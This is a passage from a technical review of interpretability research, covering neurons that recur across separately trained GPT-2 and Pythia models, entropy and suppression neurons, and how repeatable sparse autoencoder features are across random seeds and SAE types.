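A neuron can also be described by its effect on the prediction. The last step of a transformer multiplies the final stream vector by the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. If w_out is the neuron's output weights, then the product W_U · w_out approximates how the neuron changes each token's logit when it is active.

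From these products, Gurnee and colleagues identified three kinds of neuron in the later layers. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens and leave most others unchanged. One raises the logits of the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. Suppression neurons lower the logits of such a set, for example all tokens with an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary in two, for example by raising the logits of every token that begins with a space and lowering those of every other token. Nearly all the recurring neurons in later layers belong to one of these kinds.

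These neurons were distributed over the layers in much the same way in the five GPT-2 medium models. Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network onwards, until a sudden shift towards suppression neurons near the end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. Unlike the 1.27% figure, this kind of recurrence does not involve matching individual neurons between models, so two networks can have the same proportion of suppression neurons in their last layers without having any individual neuron in common.

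Suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons respond when a token from the set, such as a year, is plausible but not certain, and slightly lower its probability. Since many prediction and suppression neurons affect the same set, the model may be combining several imperfect estimates of whether the next token belongs to that set.

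Other neurons act on attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each bring in information from earlier positions. A head divides a total weight of 1 among those positions, and often puts nearly all of it on the marker at the start of the text. In one GPT-2 medium model, the median head's output for this marker was 19.4 times smaller than for an average token, so attending to it effectively switches the head off. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons whose output weights push a head towards the marker, and tested one in layer 4 by deleting its contribution to the input of a single head in layer 5. The head then attended less to the marker and its output grew. The paper's handful of such examples, all from GPT-2 medium, show that the mechanism exists but not how often it recurs across seeds.

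### Entropy neurons in GPT-2 and other families

Research on the best-studied role began with a puzzling neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium. It had the fifteenth-largest weights in the model, but its effect on the logits varied less from token to token than that of any other neuron. A last-layer neuron can influence the output only through the logits, so the large weights seemed to serve no purpose.

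Gurnee and colleagues traced the effect to layer normalisation, which divides the stream vector by its standard deviation just before the unembedding. If a neuron writes a large vector in a direction that W_U maps almost to zero, the standard deviation grows, so normalisation shrinks everything else in the stream. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. If the standard deviation doubles, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become about 67%, 24% and 9%. The ranking is the same, but the prediction is less confident, so its entropy is higher. When the researchers fixed the neuron at larger values, the entropy rose while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. A second neuron, one layer earlier, writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.886) and lowers the entropy. GPT-2 small has a similar pair.

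Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*) tested this explanation by replacing a neuron's activation with its average, once letting the normalisation adjust and once holding it fixed. For 100 random neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small, holding the normalisation fixed made no significant difference to the effect of the replacement. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the effect. They also found that W_U nearly erases about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions, and that entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those dimensions.

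The same analysis gave broadly consistent results in GPT-2 medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. In GPT-2 small, capping one entropy neuron's activation at its average lowered the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70% on repeated text, where models become very sure of the next token. Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. These neurons move the prediction towards or away from the overall frequency of each token.

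In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) extended the search for entropy neurons to Phi-1.5, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and a larger Pythia model. They selected 0.07% to 0.2% of the neurons in the last layer, or about six in GPT-2 small and ten in Llama-3-8B. Because they chose the fewest neurons with the clearest characteristics, these proportions depend on their cut-off as much as on the models. In Llama-3-8B the selected neurons had smaller weights than the rest, although researchers found the first entropy neurons by looking for large weights.

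The weights alone also do not prove that a neuron has this function. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports the same set of entropy neurons in fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, including copies with layer normalisation removed, where the proposed mechanism cannot operate. Fine-tuned copies inherit their weights, so this is not recurrence across training runs. The searches in other model families do cover separately trained models, but they look for neurons with a particular role and do not correlate activations between models, so they do not measure the recurrence rate.

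### Near-duplicates

Many recurring neurons have near-duplicates within their own model. Several may respond to the same word, and Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 that respond to the start-of-text marker. One neuron with larger output weights could seemingly replace several near-duplicates.

Gurnee and colleagues consider five explanations for the duplicate neurons. Weight decay might favour spreading a job over several neurons, because it penalises squared weights, so two output vectors of half the length incur half the penalty of one at full length. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, could favour spare neurons, although in these models it acted on the layer's output and not on the neurons. Some duplicates might be left over from an earlier stage of training. Others might respond to the same common tokens but to different rare ones. Finally, the duplicates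 might form an ensemble whose averaged output is more accurate than any single neuron's. When the researchers compared the neurons' weights, they found very few exact copies, which favours the last two explanations.

Duplicate neurons can share one best match, and each is counted, so the 1,253 neurons must represent fewer than 1,253 distinct functions. GPT-2 small also has more neurons with similar weights than the other two models, which may explain some of its higher recurrence rate.

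### Recurrence during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, examined the five GPT-2 small models partway through training, at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps. These are 25%, 50% and 75% of the full run. Using 5 million tokens, they obtained the following shares of recurring neurons:

| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
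|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 doubles the share of neurons that recur, while training for 300,000 steps instead of 100,000 raises the share at 0.5 by only a fifth.

The two studies count recurring neurons differently, so the difference between 5.71% at 300,000 steps and 4.16% in the finished models doesn't show that recurrence declines towards the end of training. Gurnee and colleagues average a neuron's excess correlation over the four other models and then apply the threshold once. Nandan and colleagues apply the threshold separately for each of the four models, which gives four sets of recurring neurons, and average the percentages. A neuron with excess correlations of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 has an average of 0.475, so it fails the first rule, but it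 belongs to three of the four sets under the second. A neuron with 0.8, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.45 has an average of about 0.54, so it passes the first rule, but it belongs to only one of the four sets.

These two kinds of discrepancy are unlikely to cancel out. At 300,000 steps, 5.62% of neurons have a pairwise excess correlation between 0.4 and 0.5, just below the threshold, and only 3.30% have one between 0.5 and 0.6, just above it. A single high correlation that arises by chance can put a neuron over the threshold, so the pairwise rule probably gives higher figures for that reason alone. The text sample was also twenty times smaller.

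More than 80% of the neurons that recurred across runs at one checkpoint still recurred at the next. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest around layers 3 to 5. Neurons continued to recur mostly because each network's weights changed little between checkpoints late in training.

At the first checkpoint Nandan and colleagues studied, the share of recurring neurons was already 83% of its value at the last, although they describe their study as showing how these neurons emerge. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked at earlier stages of training in Pythia models, with two seeds for each size. They counted a pair of neurons if each was the other's best match, with no minimum correlation. At 160 million parameters there were 97 such pairs before training, 5,192 after 1,000 steps, 2,905 after 10,000 and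 3,156 at the end. At 410 million the count also peaked early, at 9,770, then fell to 3,787 before recovering to 5,178. The three smaller sizes had no comparable early peak.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar pattern in models' predictions, which first converge sharply across seeds, then diverge sharply, and later converge again slowly. One possible explanation for both patterns, which neither study tests, is that all runs begin by learning the same simple regularities, such as which tokens are common, and only later diverge.

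### Whether recurring neurons matter more

Nandan and colleagues also set the recurring neurons to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The change was substantial, and by far the largest for neurons in the first layer. But they write that "ablating all non-universal neurons produces minimal change".

Taken literally, this is very hard to believe. At 300,000 steps, about 2,100 of the 36,864 neurons recur. Setting the other 34,800 or so to zero would remove most of what the twelve feed-forward layers compute, and a language model could hardly predict equally well without it. The description of the method mentions "control (non-universal) neurons" but does not give their number or explain how they were chosen. The control may have been only a small sample, but the comparison would then still depend on the size of that sample, and the experiment as reported cannot show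 that recurring neurons are more important.

A better-controlled experiment by Dravid and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They zeroed the 2,672 neurons of Pythia-160M that have a mutual best match in GPT-2, and compared this with zeroing five random sets of 2,672 other neurons, distributed over the layers in the same proportions. Zeroing the matched neurons made prediction disproportionately worse. But recurring neurons tend to have large weights, and the random sets were not chosen to have similar weight sizes, so other neurons with equally large weights might matter just as much.

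### Larger models and other families

The three percentages from Gurnee and colleagues don't show clearly how model size affects recurrence. GPT-2 medium has a much lower rate than GPT-2 small, which suggests that recurrence falls as models grow, but Pythia-160M has the same number of neurons as GPT-2 small and a rate close to that of GPT-2 medium. The two small models also differ in training text, in how they represent position, and in dropout, which GPT-2 used and Pythia did not. Gurnee and colleagues left the question open until someone could compare larger models trained from different seeds.

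The Pythia runs of Dravid and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because the training text and procedure were the same at every size:

| Pythia model | Neurons | Matches before training | Matches after training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31M | 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
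| 410M | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The number of matches grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 0.68. With ten times as many neurons, there are about 4.8 times as many matches, so the share of neurons that match roughly halves. Two neurons can be each other's best match even if their correlation is weak, so the shares are well above Gurnee's (8.6% against 1.26% for Pythia-160M) and only the trend is comparable.

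The trend could be a side effect of the matching rule. If each model has several near-duplicate neurons for the same function, many of them will not be part of a mutual best match, so more duplicates would lower the share of matched neurons even if the models had just as much in common. Dravid and colleagues partly address this by also accepting pairs in which each neuron is among the other's top few matches. This produced more pairs, but the number of pairs still grew more slowly than the number of neurons, with a similar exponent.

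Dravid and colleagues then compared models from different families: Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5, with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. The models' tokenizers divide text differently, so they split it only where both tokenizers have a boundary and averaged each neuron's activations within the resulting pieces. The exponents were between about 0.5 and 0.7. When they shuffled one model's activations so that the two models' positions no longer corresponded, only 20 to 100 matches remained, so the large counts depend on responses to the same text.

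Changing the model family reduces the number of matches surprisingly little. In Pythia-160M, 2,672 neurons (7.2%) match neurons in GPT-2, compared with 8.6% for a second Pythia run. Gurnee and colleagues had expected a change of seed to give an upper bound for larger changes, and it does here, but only narrowly. The matched neurons evidently do not depend on one particular training text or tokenizer. However, this is only one pair of models, and without a minimum correlation, the matches between families may be weaker.

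Recurring neurons in larger Pythia models are also increasingly active on code and mathematics, although all sizes were trained on the same text. For example, Dravid and colleagues used one recurring neuron from Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript from functions in six programming languages. It scored 0.98 on F1, a measure of accuracy that is 1 for a perfect selection. A non-recurring neuron from the same layer that also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09.

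### Two readings of the low count

The low count may mean that the networks learned different features, or only that they divide the same features differently among their neurons. Gurnee and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and take their result as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of what a network does.

A calculation by Dravid and colleagues shows how the second reading would produce low correlations. Suppose that one neuron in each network responds mainly to the same feature. For each neuron, let s be the variance that comes from this feature divided by the variance that comes from everything else. If everything else is unrelated between the networks, the two neurons' correlation is

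ρ = 1 / √((1 + 1/s)(1 + 1/s′))

When s and s′ are equal, this reduces to s/(1 + s), the fraction of each neuron's variance that the shared feature accounts for. If French text accounts for 80% of the variance of a neuron in each model, the two neurons have a correlation of 0.8. At 30%, the correlation is 0.3 and the pair fails the usual thresholds, even if both networks represent French equally well by spreading it over many neurons.

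They use the same quantity to explain why the share falls with size. Features differ in importance, with the feature of rank r having importance proportional to r^(−β) for some β above 1, and a network with N neurons has a limited capacity for giving features clean neurons:

maximise Σ_r r^(−β) · log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ_r s_r ≤ κN

Here κ is a constant, and the logarithm means that making an already clean neuron cleaner brings little benefit. In the best solution, s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features up to a cut-off rank r₀ and zero for all others. Both the cut-off and the number of features with a neuron clean enough to be matched grow as N^(1/β), which is slower than N because β is above 1. An exponent of 0.68 corresponds to a β of about 1.5.

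However, Dravid and colleagues did not measure β independently, so the model accounts for the shape of the trend but does not predict its steepness. It also assumes that the networks have the same features. The model shows only that the second reading is consistent with the counts.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, reach a related result for an idealised classification task in which a known set of hidden variables determines the data. They prove that a network with enough dimensions does best by representing the relevant variables linearly, but the task does not determine which linear mixture each neuron contains. Each neuron represents exactly one variable only if the variables follow a particular sparse distribution, activations are non-negative, there is pressure to keep them small, and there are exactly as many neurons as variables. In simulations with ten seeds, every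 version of the network recovered the variables up to a linear mixture, but only the version with sparse variables and non-negative activations had neurons that lined up with single variables. A language model that represents more features than it has neurons does not meet the condition that the two numbers be equal.

Some neurons without a counterpart may well encode knowledge that only one of the runs acquired. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of smaller models diverge early and never converge again across runs, so these models do differ in what they have learned. Agreement was higher for frequent tokens and function words than for rare tokens and content words.

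But if such differences were the main reason for the low count, larger models should have a higher share of matching neurons, because their predictions converge more. Instead, their share is lower. This is probably the best evidence that the count is low because neurons are a poor unit of comparison, not because the networks are dissimilar. It isn't conclusive, because two models can reach the same predictions through different internal steps. At a much coarser level, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that four models with different seeds develop strikingly similar large-scale structure, with smaller differences that it doesn't explain.

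Most non-recurring neurons have bell-shaped activity, which could mean either that they add up many unrelated features or that they have learned very little. Telling these apart requires a unit of analysis that separates the mixed features. Dictionary features are meant to do this, but they can help only if retraining the dictionary on the same model gives the same features.

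## Dictionary features when only the dictionary's seed changes

Two SAEs trained on the same model may learn different features, and the size of this difference is the baseline for any comparison between models. Researchers measure it by training several SAEs on the same layer, each starting from different random weights.

In the two main experiments, one by Paulo and Belrose and the other by Gerasimov and colleagues, every SAE was also trained on the same text in the same order, so only the starting weights varied. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, which uses the same design, warns that a shared order probably makes features easier to match, so the published rates may be somewhat higher than two fully independent training runs would give.

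### Two seeds, then nine

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens of the Pile for each SAE. Two SAEs shared 42% of their features under their strict rule, which requires the encoder and decoder matchings to agree. In the first version of the paper, from January 2025, they wrote that close to 60% of the learned features could depend on the seed.

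Most features either had a close counterpart or had nothing similar in the other SAE. The average cosine similarity was 0.72 where the two matchings agreed on a partner and 0.33 where they disagreed.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs and compared all 36 pairs. About 35% of the features in an SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of a match in each of the other SAEs, only about 1.3% (0.58⁸) would have no match. Features must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur.

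The share of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as the number of SAEs grew. A curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline significantly better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some features would remain unique to one SAE however many were trained, though this extrapolates from nine SAEs.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model tested, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs seem to diverge as they get larger. But the Llama SAEs had four times as many features as the Pythia ones and were trained on different text, so the lower figure can't be attributed to the size of the language model.

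### Interpretable features without a partner

Paulo and Belrose tested whether the unmatched features were units that had failed to learn anything. They had another language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, write a short explanation of each feature from 40 examples of text. The model then used the explanation to guess which of 200 other passages activated the feature. Half of them did, so random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, and the model averaged 0.72. Features that recurred in more SAEs scored higher on average, but many features found in only one SAE also had high scores.

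One unmatched feature, whose explanation scored 0.865, responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner had a cosine of 0.10 with it and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. Another feature, whose explanation scored 0.91, responds to definite articles and other common words in legal language. Its partner, at a cosine of 0.27, had a poor explanation about punctuation and short connecting words. For comparison, one pair with a cosine of 0.97 had almost the same explanation in both SAEs, adverbs of frequency such as "often".

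Paulo and Belrose chose the unmatched examples because the explanation was good in one SAE and poor in the other. The examples show that a training run can miss an interpretable feature, but not how often this happens. They also come from legal text, and the second SAE may well have represented such text with a different set of features.

### Reappearance in 96 dictionaries

Two or even nine SAEs give only a rough idea of how often a particular feature recurs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token, and was trained on 1 billion tokens of web text.

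On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 SAEs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 91 SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most four. For the overall average to be 75%, the remaining 38% must reappear in roughly 60% of SAEs on average, so most of them are not accidents of a single run.

Gerasimov and colleagues next tested how much stable and unstable features contribute. They set some features' activations to zero and measured how much this reduced explained variance, the share of the variation in the model's activations that the SAE reconstructs. They also replaced the original vector in GPT-2 with the altered reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Because unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones), the researchers zeroed four unstable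 features for every stable one. They chose the features at random and repeated each test ten times.

Removing many unstable features had little effect on explained variance and only a modest effect on prediction. Removing a quarter as many stable features did much more damage to both. This four-to-one ratio more than offsets the difference in how often the features are active, since four average unstable features are active about 1.6 times as often as one stable feature. But it doesn't correct for activation strength. Stable features more often have very large activations, which may account for some of their greater effect.

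### What the two groups respond to

Gerasimov and colleagues also used Qwen3-32B to generate explanations for the features. Unstable features tend to respond to the spelling of words, and stable ones to their meaning or grammatical role. Typical explanations for unstable features include words that begin with "Tor", words that begin with "ve", and surnames that begin with "Hart". The stable features include ones for reflexive pronouns, words related to peace and calm, and phrases that express a purpose, such as "so as to".

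The word "substring" occurs in 38.9% of the explanations of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features, while "phrase" occurs in 4.1% of the explanations of unstable features and 32.0% of those of stable features. These counts leave out explanations that poorly predicted when the feature is active. The two groups of explanations differ enough that GPT-5, given 100 labelled examples, correctly sorted 88 of 100 new ones without being told what the groups were.

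The legal features for which Paulo and Belrose found no partner don't fit this pattern well, since they depend on the kind of document as well as on spelling. But Paulo and Belrose chose those features because they had good explanations, and the pattern in GPT-2 is only a tendency.

Rare features are also less likely to recur. Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M with different seeds, paired their features one-to-one and grouped the pairs by how often they were active:

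| Activations per million tokens | Pairs | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

However, a feature's frequency only weakly predicts whether it will recur. In *Neighbor Crowding*, frequency alone predicted which features were stable with a score of 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest features had no counterparts in the eight other SAEs and the most common had counterparts in all eight, but between these extremes the number of counterparts did not rise steadily with frequency. Many features with no counterparts were active more often than the average feature with counterparts in all eight.

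### Why the two headline figures differ

Paulo and Belrose's 42% is comparable to the mean reappearance rate of 75% in Gerasimov and colleagues. The 42% is the share of features with a match in one other SAE, and the 75% is the share one would expect to find in any one other SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues' 52% is the share with a match in nearly all of 95 SAEs, so its closeness to 42% doesn't show that the two studies agree.

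| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the SAEs were trained | Pythia-160M, output of the sixth feed-forward layer | GPT-2, residual stream at layer 7 |
| Features per SAE | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 1 billion |
| Matching rule | Encoder and decoder agree on a one-to-one partner, both cosines at least 0.7 | Best decoder cosine at least 0.7 |
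| Expected match in one other SAE | 42% | About 75% |
| Few or no matches | 35%, in none of 8 | 10%, in at most 4 of 95 |

Compared this way, the results are further apart than they first appear. One-to-one matching explains hardly any of the gap, since both papers found that it gives nearly the same matches as best-match. The longer training in the Pythia experiment can't explain the gap either, because it should have raised that experiment's rate.

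The requirement that encoders also match is a more likely cause. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* applied both tests to the same SAEs. In one set trained on images of handwritten digits, 48% of features had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with some feature of another SAE, but only 1.7% also passed Paulo and Belrose's test. For SAEs trained on Pythia-70M with a penalty on large weights, the two figures were about 50% and 35%. The stricter test can remove less than a third of the matches or nearly all of them, depending on the SAE.

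Neither experiment separates the effect of the rule from the effects of the language model, the layer and the number of features.

Matching features by decoder cosine alone is a looser rule, and it could accept features that merely point in similar directions. *Neighbor Crowding* tested this for SAEs on Pythia-70M by comparing the activations of features matched this way. The activations of stable features had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of their best match in another SAE and no more than 0.03 with those of the second-best. The decoder-only rule therefore seems to find genuine counterparts, at least for stable features.

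### How the type of SAE changes the rate

The sparsity rule matters a good deal. Gerasimov and colleagues compared five rules on layer 7 of GPT-2, using dictionaries of 16,384 features. One rule, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single dictionary to work with several numbers of active features.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
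| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

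At about 60 active features, 81% of the ReLU SAE's features are stable and almost none are unstable, but it reconstructs activations less accurately than TopK or JumpReLU. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction.

But poorer reconstruction can't be the whole explanation. The ReLU SAE with 91 active features and the TopK SAE with 32 explain nearly the same share of variance (0.856 and 0.862), yet 76% of the ReLU features are stable, compared with 62% of the TopK features. Similarly, the JumpReLU SAE with 93 active features matches the explained variance of the TopK SAE with 80 and has a third as many unstable features.

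Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. They point out that SAE training has many local optima, meaning solutions that no small change to the weights can improve, and that different starting weights can lead to different optima. TopK may make this worse because a feature's activation drops abruptly to zero when another feature displaces it from the top k.

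Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with TopK and BatchTopK SAEs scoring higher than ReLU SAEs. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had an average matched cosine of about 0.80. They tried several settings for each type and kept the one that was most consistent between runs, so 0.80 is close to the best that TopK achieved in their search. Their score also averages over all features, including those that activate very rarely, which were more numerous in the ReLU SAEs and lowered the average. The ranking of SAE types evidently depends on how researchers tune them and which score they use.

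Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency from TopK. Suppose that a dictionary of M features reconstructs its data perfectly with k active features at a time, and that no two different sets of activations of this kind produce the same vector. A theorem then guarantees that every such dictionary is the same, apart from the order and scale of its features, provided that the data include a suitable collection of

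n = k · C(M, k)²

vectors, where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. With 16 features and three active, n is 940,800. With 16,384 features and 64 active, it is more than 10³⁶⁰, far beyond any text collection, and real SAEs do not reconstruct perfectly. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to SAEs on language models. Fewer vectors can be enough in practice: in a test with 16 artificial features and 50,000 vectors, TopK SAEs recovered the true features with an average cosine of 0.97, against 0.63 for ReLU.

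The similarity of features across seeds also depends on the training objective. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small in three ways. SAEs trained to reconstruct the activation vector learned similar features from different seeds. SAEs trained only to preserve the model's predictions learned quite different features, although the predictions were much the same. SAEs trained to preserve the predictions and also reconstruct the activations of later layers again learned similar features. Evidently, many different sets of features can produce the same predictions, and the extra requirement rules most of them out.

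### Active features, width and training length

Allowing more active features makes TopK dictionaries less repeatable across seeds. In GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 80 improved reconstruction but lowered the share of stable features from 62% to 50% and more than doubled the share of unstable ones. Paulo and Belrose found the same trend in Pythia-160M.

*Neighbor Crowding* tried larger values of k on Pythia-70M, with 8,192 features and three SAEs for each value. After 1 billion tokens, 64% of features had a match in both other SAEs at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and only 3.4% at k = 256. At k = 256, 69% of the features were dead, but only about 16% of those still in use were stable. The model's residual stream has 512 dimensions, so at k = 256 the SAE can use half that many features on each token. That is hardly sparse, and there may be many equally good ways to choose the features.

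The effect of width, the number of features in the dictionary, is less consistent. Paulo and Belrose report that wider SAEs on Pythia-160M overlap less. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the direction depends on the model and layer:

| Model and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 33.9% stable, 21.9% unstable | 35.6%, 16.1% | 38.7%, 8.8% |
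| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48.4%, 3.1% | 47.0%, 3.5% | 43.3%, 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42.1%, 13.6% | 55.8%, 10.9% | 63.4%, 4.9% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51.3%, 6.2% | 56.9%, 9.6% | 31.6%, 46.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68.1%, 0.5% | 62.9%, 0.8% | 50.9%, 2.0% |

At layer 4, wider dictionaries were more stable in both GPT-2 and Pythia. In Gemma 2 2B, they were less stable at every layer tested. At Pythia's layer 7, the share of stable features rose at first and then fell sharply. In these measurements, 44.7% of features at GPT-2's layer 7 were stable and 8.0% were unstable, compared with 52.2% and 9.8% in the main experiment, so differences of a few points between settings may not mean much.

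Experiments on artificial data suggest one possible explanation for this mixed pattern. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with room for 160. The SAEs matched the true features well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but matched each other less closely (0.77), because several units could represent the same true feature and how they did so varied between runs. With 800 true features and room for only 80, both figures dropped, to 0.75 and 0.60, because no SAE could represent all the features. A dictionary can be too wide or too narrow to be repeatable, and the best width depends on how many features the layer contains, which nobody knows for a real language model.

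Feature stability also does not seem to decline steadily with model size. Gemma 2 2B is more than ten times as large as GPT-2 small, yet at most 4.2% of its dictionary features were unstable in any setting tested.

Longer training makes features more repeatable, up to a point. *Neighbor Crowding* reports that, among features that were clearly either stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million training tokens and 76% after 1 billion. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs for between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell quickly, then levelled off near 8%, down only slightly from 10% at 1 billion tokens. The stable share was still rising at 10 billion, but the rise was slowing. Insufficient training explains some of the disagreement between seeds, but a small group of unstable features apparently remains however long training continues.

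The rest of the training procedure can matter even more than any of these choices. *Stable and Steerable* and *Neighbor Crowding* both used TopK SAEs on the same layer of the same Pythia model, but *Stable and Steerable* used twice as many features. Fewer than 10% of its features had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with a feature from another seed, while 64% of the features in *Neighbor Crowding* had matches in both other seeds. Both figures use only decoder directions, so the matching rule can't explain the difference. Shorter training in *Stable and Steerable* might, since the match rate in *Neighbor Crowding* was low at 50 million tokens, but the different width and other settings could also contribute.

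### Making dictionaries more repeatable

*Stable and Steerable* also added an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, to the SAE's loss. By the strict encoder-and-decoder rule, the shared fraction of living features rose from under 2% to about 35%. But most features died. With 40 active features per token, only 1,699 of 16,384 survived. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the percentage did, from under about 330 to roughly 600. The paper suggests that the penalty may work largely by finding a suitable dictionary size, but it does not compare the result with an ordinary SAE of that size.

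Gerasimov and colleagues instead kept the full number of features. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and used the 16,384 that reappeared most often as the starting point for a new SAE. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. An SAE started from the features that reappeared least often did worse than one started from random weights and trained for just as long.

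The trade-off between stability and reconstruction is therefore avoidable, but avoiding it requires training several SAEs first. Some features became less repeatable during the further training, which suggests that directions found in only a few runs can still be useful for reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features are different ways of dividing up a region of activation space that recurs across runs.

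### Earlier reports of more than 90%

Before Paulo and Belrose's results, SAEs had seemed highly repeatable. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared same-size SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found that 94% of features had a counterpart with a decoder cosine similarity above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose cite this paper and one by Braun and colleagues for overlaps above 90%, but Braun and colleagues show the similarity in a chart and do not give such a percentage in the text.

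Paulo and Belrose suggest that these SAEs overlapped more because they were smaller and used ReLU instead of TopK. Size is a doubtful explanation. Braun and colleagues' SAEs started with 46,080 features, about 26,000 of which were alive in the SAE they analysed, so these SAEs were not clearly smaller than the 32,768-feature SAEs on Pythia. Leask and colleagues' dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 features.

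The type of SAE is a better explanation. Both earlier papers used ReLU with an L1 penalty, which also produced the most stable features in the comparison on GPT-2. The 81% stable share there is compatible with the 94% that Leask and colleagues found. A feature that reappears in 85 of 95 SAEs isn't stable under Gerasimov and colleagues' definition, but it would have an 89% chance of a match in any one other SAE. The remaining difference from 42% must come partly from the matching rule, because Leask and colleagues compared only decoder directions and let several features match the same one.

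Leask and colleagues also provide some justification for the 0.7 threshold, which Gerasimov and colleagues adopted from them. They added features one at a time from an SAE with 1,536 features to one with 768 and measured the effect on reconstruction. Features whose highest cosine similarity to any feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 usually improved reconstruction because they added new information, while those above 0.7 usually made it worse because they duplicated information the SAE already represented. But when they repeated the test with two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the dividing line was at about 0.4. A fixed threshold of 0.7 may therefore be too strict for some models, and some features counted as unmatched may be redundant with features in the other SAE.

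### One starting seed for all of Gemma Scope

Many researchers rely on published SAEs, which may share a random seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed.

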